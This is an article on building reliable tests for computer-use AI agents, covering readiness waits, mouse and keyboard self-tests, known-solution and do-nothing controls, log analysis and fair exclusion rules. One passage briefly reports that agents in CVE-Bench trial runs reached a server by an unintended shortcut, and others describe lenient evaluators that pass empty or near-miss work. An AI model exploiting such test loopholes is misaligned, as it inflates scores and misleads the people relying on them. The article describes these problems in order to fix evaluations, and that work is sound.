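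Next, the script sets the software versions, screen resolution, click settings, keyboard layout and machine resources, and turns off automatic updates. It should then read each value back from the program that uses it. On Linux, for example, the desktop may report a double-click threshold of 600 milliseconds while one application still uses its toolkit's default of 400.

Many setup scripts then wait a fixed time, such as three seconds, for programs to load. If a program takes longer than that in one run out of 20, about 5 of 100 tasks will start in the wrong state. A longer delay slows down every run and can still be too short when the machine is unusually slow. Waiting for a readiness signal, a condition that the script checks repeatedly until it is true, is safer. For the spreadsheet task, the condition could be that the file manager window exists, has focus and responds to a harmless request.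 If this takes more than two minutes, the script records a setup failure and does not start the agent.

Software developers have long had the same problem with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail with no change to the program. Romano, Song and colleagues examined 235 such tests of web and Android interfaces in *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (2021). About 45% were flaky because they did not wait properly. One test clicked a button as soon as it was visible, when the shading behind a dialog could still be covering it.

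Developers repaired the waiting mechanism in 43 of the 235 cases and added or lengthened a delay in 21. One project raised a delay from 3 seconds to 10, which made failures rarer but left the cause in place. Waiting is still a leading cause of flakiness, accounting for 18 of the 53 repaired tests in *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025). XLANG Lab similarly repaired the waiting mechanism in OSWorld's file-opening command, which now waits for the file to open.

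Once the agent has started, it is partly responsible for waiting until programs load. If the harness delays each screenshot until the window is ready, the agent doesn't have to notice that a program is still loading. The comparison is fair if every agent gets the same help, but the score will be too high as a measure of how an agent will perform in a product whose own harness doesn't wait.

### Settings that nobody thought to fix

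Testers can fix only the settings they know about. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* how much an unsuspected setting can affect a program's measured speed. They changed the size of an unused environment variable, a piece of text that the operating system loads into memory with a program. This often changed a small program's running time by about 33%, and once by almost 300%. The extra text shifted the program's data to a different place in memory, where the processor handled it faster or slower.

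Mytkowicz and colleagues tested whether a stronger optimisation setting made programs faster. For one program, the answer depended on the order in which they joined its parts into a finished file. Across 33 orders, the speed with the stronger setting ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 times the speed without it. Each result was repeatable, so more runs with one order would only have confirmed that order's answer. They also surveyed 133 recent papers from four computing conferences and found none that dealt with the problem adequately.

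A frozen test machine could favour one computer-use agent through an unlisted setting. Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend measuring across many randomly chosen setups, which works even if the cause is unknown. They traced the cause of one setup effect in a simulator whose code they could read, but could not confirm the explanation on a real Intel processor. For computer-use agents, the equivalent is to prepare several machines independently and run every agent on each one.

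### Testing the mouse and keyboard

When the machine is ready, a short script can test double-clicking, window focus and typing. The script must send its input through the agent's harness. If it sent two quick clicks directly to the operating system, the file would open every time, and the test would not detect a harness that pauses for 500 milliseconds between clicks.

The double-click test opens a known file and confirms that the application has loaded it. One attempt is not enough if the fault is intermittent. A machine that loses one double-click in five would pass five attempts in a row 33% of the time, but 20 in a row only 1% of the time. After 20 successes out of 20, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

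1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

and after 100 out of 100 it is about 3%. A small test window that counts double-clicks makes 100 attempts practical. The script should also try a few in each real application.

For the focus check, the script brings a window to the front and queries the operating system to see which window has focus. It then waits half a minute without sending any input and checks again, which can catch an updater or a notification that takes focus.

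The typing check enters text such as "Budget_2026/Yz@" in a field and reads it back from the application. The text includes y, z and symbols because a German keyboard layout swaps y and z and moves several symbols. A test that typed only "hello" would pass with the wrong layout.

Romano and colleagues describe a fault that resembles the failed double-click. In a test of the Android browser FirefoxLite, the testing tool clicked a shortcut that should have opened a website, but the phone registered a long press and showed a "Remove" menu. A similar fault in the same tool occurred on slow devices, and developers could reproduce it at will by shortening the time that counts as a long press.

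Testers can test their own checks the same way. If they lower the double-click threshold to 50 milliseconds and a harness that clicks every 112 milliseconds still passes, the double-click test is not working. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) applies this idea to evaluators, planting seven kinds of defect one at a time to see whether its eight checks would detect them. A real benchmark had contained one of these defects before a repair, and the checks would have caught it.

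### A known solution and an agent that does nothing

The tasks and evaluators can be broken even when input works, so two further controls test them. A script known to complete the task correctly must pass, and an agent that does nothing must fail. Neither control needs a model, so both take little compute.

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends starting each task from a clean state, freezing the environment at release and providing an automatic solver. Their work also shows why the do-nothing control is useful. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that returned empty replies scored 38%, while a GPT-4o agent scored 35%. Some requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, were deliberately impossible, and the evaluator counted an unchanged database as success on those tasks.

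The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, has the same weakness. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checked 146 of its tasks and found 23 on which doing nothing earned full marks. When refusing is the right answer, the evaluator should at least require the agent to state that the request is impossible. If the tester can't change the evaluator, they should report the score for doing nothing next to the agents' scores.

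The known-solution control revealed a different problem when Zhang and colleagues ran the official solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks on their own machines. The solutions failed on 22 tasks and produced no verdict on 10, and the environment for one more could not be built. They attributed these 33 cases to their own setup, not to the benchmark, and excluded the tasks. An agent tested without this control would probably have failed about half the tasks regardless of its ability.

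In the mouse case, a known solution that opened budget.ods with a shell command would pass on the faulty machine, so at least some known solutions should use the mouse and keyboard through the harness. The easiest way to make one is to record a successful run, but many recordings do not replay reliably. A script that finds each button by name and waits for it is safer.

An evaluator can pass both controls and still be too lenient. On another 33 τ²-bench tasks, the evaluator rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near-miss, such as a solution with one step missing or one value slightly wrong. On average, it rejected only 53% of the near-misses on those tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* also looked for evaluators that check too little. In its example, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but the evaluator checks only the stops, so a driving route would pass.

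Testers should inspect altered solutions that pass before counting them as evaluator errors. On the 33 Terminal-Bench tasks that remained, Zhang and colleagues tried 133 solutions that they had shortened or altered, and the official tests accepted 44. Of those, 34 still met every requirement of the task because the change had, for example, removed only a message. Accepting the other 10 was an evaluator error.

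The evaluator should also give the same verdict each time it judges the same result. In MCP-Atlas, where a language model judges the answers, the verdict varied on 72 of 500 tasks, even though Zhang and colleagues had set the model to minimise randomness.

### Trial runs and repeated controls

A few trial runs with real agents can reveal faults that scripts miss. In *SentinelBench (2026)*, a benchmark in which agents watch for events, one task asked for an alert if any message mentioned a failure of the payment system. Some of the other messages described problems on the checkout page, and an agent could reasonably have reported those too. The developers replaced the ambiguous messages after attempting most tasks themselves and running agents on the whole benchmark several times.

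*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends running an agent five times and looking for what its failures have in common to decide whether the task is hard or unfair. Unexpected successes are worth examining too. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always succeeded at one type of attack. The agents could directly contact a server that they were supposed to reach only through the attacked website. Closing this shortcut lowered success by 10%.

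The controls need repeating because tasks can break after release. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in the original OSWorld. They estimate that this lowered the agent UI-TARS's score on that section by 28 percentage points, the largest drop that 13 broken tasks could cause. Running the known solutions before and after a batch would also reveal a website that changed during the test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a recent benchmark, are broken.

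### Following one failed double-click through the log

Checks made before a run cannot rule out a fault that begins during the run. For each action, the harness should therefore record what the model requested, which events reached the test machine, which window had focus and how the application responded. All entries need timestamps from the same clock. The recording program uses some processing power, so it should already be running during the self-tests and should run the same way for every agent.

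Suppose that an agent is supposed to open budget.ods and the evaluator records a failure. The log could contain any of the following:

| Cause | Action requested | Events delivered | Window with focus afterwards | Application's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | Single click on the icon | One press | File manager | Selects the icon |
| Undelivered click | Double-click on the icon | One press | File manager | Selects the icon |
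| Clicks not paired | Double-click on the icon | Two presses, 512 ms apart | File manager | Selects the icon |
| Dialog in the way | Double-click on the icon | One press on the icon, one on a dialog | Dialog | Selects the icon |
| Evaluator error | Double-click on the icon | Two presses, 112 ms apart | Spreadsheet program | Opens budget.ods |

In the first three cases, the final screenshot would show the same file manager with the icon selected. The requested action shows which case is the wrong decision, and the delivered events distinguish the other two. The file is open only in the evaluator error case, so the application's response is enough to identify it.

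Testers cannot always tell from the log whether the product or the test is at fault. A slow double-click by the harness is the product's fault if the harness is part of the product under test, but a fault in the test if the tester supplied the harness to compare two models.

Most published logs contain only the model's reasoning, its actions and perhaps the screenshots. The screenshots are worth keeping, although they cannot show whether the machine received one press or two. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the 150 runs in their audit, the two language-model judges changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts. The number of evaluator errors they detected fell from 14 to 8 for one judge and from 10 to 6 for the other.

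Reading every log by hand takes a long time. Dong and colleagues suggest scanning automatically for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged, the most common failure in their audit. They have not tested such a scan, and warn that it could wrongly flag an agent that is waiting for a page to load. If the logs also record delivered events, the scan could distinguish an agent that repeats a useless click from one whose clicks never arrive.

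### An error that shows up many steps later

A failure often becomes visible later than the step that caused it. *CUADebug*, a study of 184 failed OSWorld runs, describes an agent that had to turn barely visible slide numbers red. At the second step, it tried to select the text of the number, but its single click selected the surrounding frame. The agent went on to apply the formatting and reported success, but many steps later the number was still a faint grey.

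The human reviewers traced this failure to the agent's early click. But an agent that correctly double-clicked the text might have ended up with the same frame selected if the machine did not pair the two clicks. A tester could distinguish these explanations by checking the log entry for the second step, but not by looking only at the final slide or the formatting steps just before it.

In another run, the agent had to make a line chart but produced a chart with points and no lines. At step 21, it misread the selected chart type as "Points and Lines", although the screen correctly showed "Points Only".

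The reviewers attributed 110 of the 184 failures to reasoning and control, 36 to perception, 25 to choosing the wrong target or carrying out the action wrongly, and 13 to the system, a category that includes timing faults and evaluator errors. Environment faults caused a small minority of the failures, as far as the reviewers could tell from the available records.

*CUADebug* also includes a program that diagnoses failed runs automatically. Its diagnoses were least accurate for system faults, with an F1 score of 0.35 compared with 0.59 to 0.85 for the other groups. The F1 score combines the share of the program's diagnoses that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The score for system faults is very uncertain because it rests on only 13 cases, but a tester still should not rely on such a program alone to rule out faults in the environment. The program worked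 from screenshots, requested actions and the agent's reasoning, and a record of delivered events would presumably improve its diagnoses.

### Excluding runs without favouring an agent

Testers can reasonably discard a result when the log shows that the environment spoiled the run. But they may look harder for excuses when their preferred agent fails. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and solve 60. A slow window affects 15 of each agent's runs, of which 10 fail and 5 pass.

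| What the team excludes | New agent | Old agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 / 100 = 60.0% | 60 / 100 = 60.0% |
| The new agent's 10 affected failures | 60 / 90 = 66.7% | 60 / 100 = 60.0% |
| Both agents' affected failures | 60 / 90 = 66.7% | 60 / 90 = 66.7% |
| All affected runs, passed or failed | 55 / 85 = 64.7% | 55 / 85 = 64.7% |

The team gives the new agent a 6.7-point lead over an equally good old agent by excluding only the new agent's failures as "environment faults". Each of the ten exclusions may be justified, but the comparison is biased because the team didn't apply the same standard to the old agent.

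Excluding both agents' affected failures restores the tie but makes both scores too high, because the 5 affected passes still count. The last row avoids this problem. It is a good estimate of how the agents would do without the fault if the slow window affected tasks at random, but not if it affected mostly hard tasks.

The team should write its exclusion rule before the runs and base it on recorded events, not on the verdict. For example, the rule could exclude any run where the harness delivered fewer clicks than the model issued, or where the machine failed a self-test just before or after the run. A program can apply such a rule to every run without using the agent's name or the result.

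Some cases will need human judgment. Reviewers should receive the logs without the agent's name or the verdict and decide independently, as the two groups of people did in Dong and colleagues' audit. Even so, a reviewer may recognise an agent by its habits. Zhang and colleagues follow a useful rule in their work on evaluators. Whenever a result contradicts what they expected, they decide by hand what caused it and never simply drop it.

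Rerunning an excluded task is usually better than leaving it out of the score. Anthropic found that most tasks that crashed under its strictest memory limit would have failed anyway. If an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks and crashes on 6 others, leaving out the crashes raises its score to 50/94, or 53.2%. If the agent fails all 6 when they are rerun on a working machine, the correct score is 50%.

The team must rerun affected passes as well as affected failures. In the earlier example, rerunning only the new agent's 10 affected failures would give it a second attempt at those tasks. With a 60% chance of success on each, its expected score would rise from 60 to 66.

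Crashes are hard to classify because the agent may have caused them, for instance by installing a package too large for the machine's memory. Excluding such a run would hide a weakness in the agent. The rule can exclude only runs that crashed because of faults the agent did not cause, such as a failed server or a lost network connection, and count all other crashes as failures.

If the team reports how many problems it excluded, readers can calculate how much the exclusions could have changed the score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. A hypothetical model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0%. On all 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed every missing problem and 71.4% if it solved them all. This range would be 4.6 points wide for any score, because the 23 missing problems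 are 4.6% of 500.

### What to disclose

Another team should be able to rebuild the test from the report and judge whether a difference in scores could come from the environment. That requires:

- the versions of the model, harness, benchmark and evaluator, with the reasoning setting and the limits on steps and time
- the operating system image, application versions and automation software
- the screen resolution and scaling, the double-click threshold and the interval between the harness's two clicks
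- the guaranteed memory and processing power, the hard limits, and the number of runs in progress at once
- the hardware or service that ran the model, the network connection, and the dates and times of the runs
- the number of runs per task and the spread of the scores
- the results of the self-tests, the known solutions and the do-nothing agent
- the exclusion rule, the number of runs excluded for each agent, and the scores with and without them
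- the logs and screenshots for passes as well as failures

The list includes the spread of scores because scores vary from run to run even when the set-up stays the same, as Bjarnason and colleagues found. Dong and colleagues also ask for prices, so that readers can compare what each successful task costs.

Few benchmarks disclose this much. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular ones in 2025, and none met all of the checklist's reporting requirements. The documentation for eight of them did not describe weaknesses in their design. Published tasks and logs can end up in training data, which is one reason to keep part of a test private, but a team can do that and still publish the test's settings, controls and exclusion counts.

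### Clean test machines and ordinary computers

A common objection is that hardly anyone works on a machine this clean. Office computers have pop-ups, slow disks and unchecked settings, so an agent's score in a clean environment may overstate how well it will do on them. Cleaning can also remove evidence of real faults. In 73 of the 235 cases that Romano and colleagues studied, developers dealt with a flaky test by deleting it, so it could no longer catch any real defects.

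The objection is strongest when testers adjust the machine to suit the agent. Suppose the self-test shows that a product's double-clicks don't register because the two clicks are 512 milliseconds apart. The team can shorten the interval in the harness or raise the machine's threshold to 600 milliseconds. Either change makes the self-test pass, but if the team raises the threshold, the product will still fail on customers' computers that have the usual one. A test machine should have known, ordinary settings, even where other settings would produce a higher score.

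It is better to measure a score in a clean environment first, then add chosen disturbances, the same for every agent, and report the second score separately. If the environment is left messy and pop-ups appear by accident, one agent may get five and another none, and nobody can repeat the test.

Separate scores also let readers weight the results themselves. An agent that solves 80% of tasks on the clean machine and 60% with disturbances will solve 78% in an office where one task in ten is disturbed, and 70% where half are. A single score from an uncontrolled machine combines the two rates in unknown proportions.

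However, testers can add only the disturbances they think of, and they rarely know how common each one is in practice. Some of this information is easy to collect. A company considering an agent could run the double-click, focus and typing tests on a sample of its computers and count how many fail each test.
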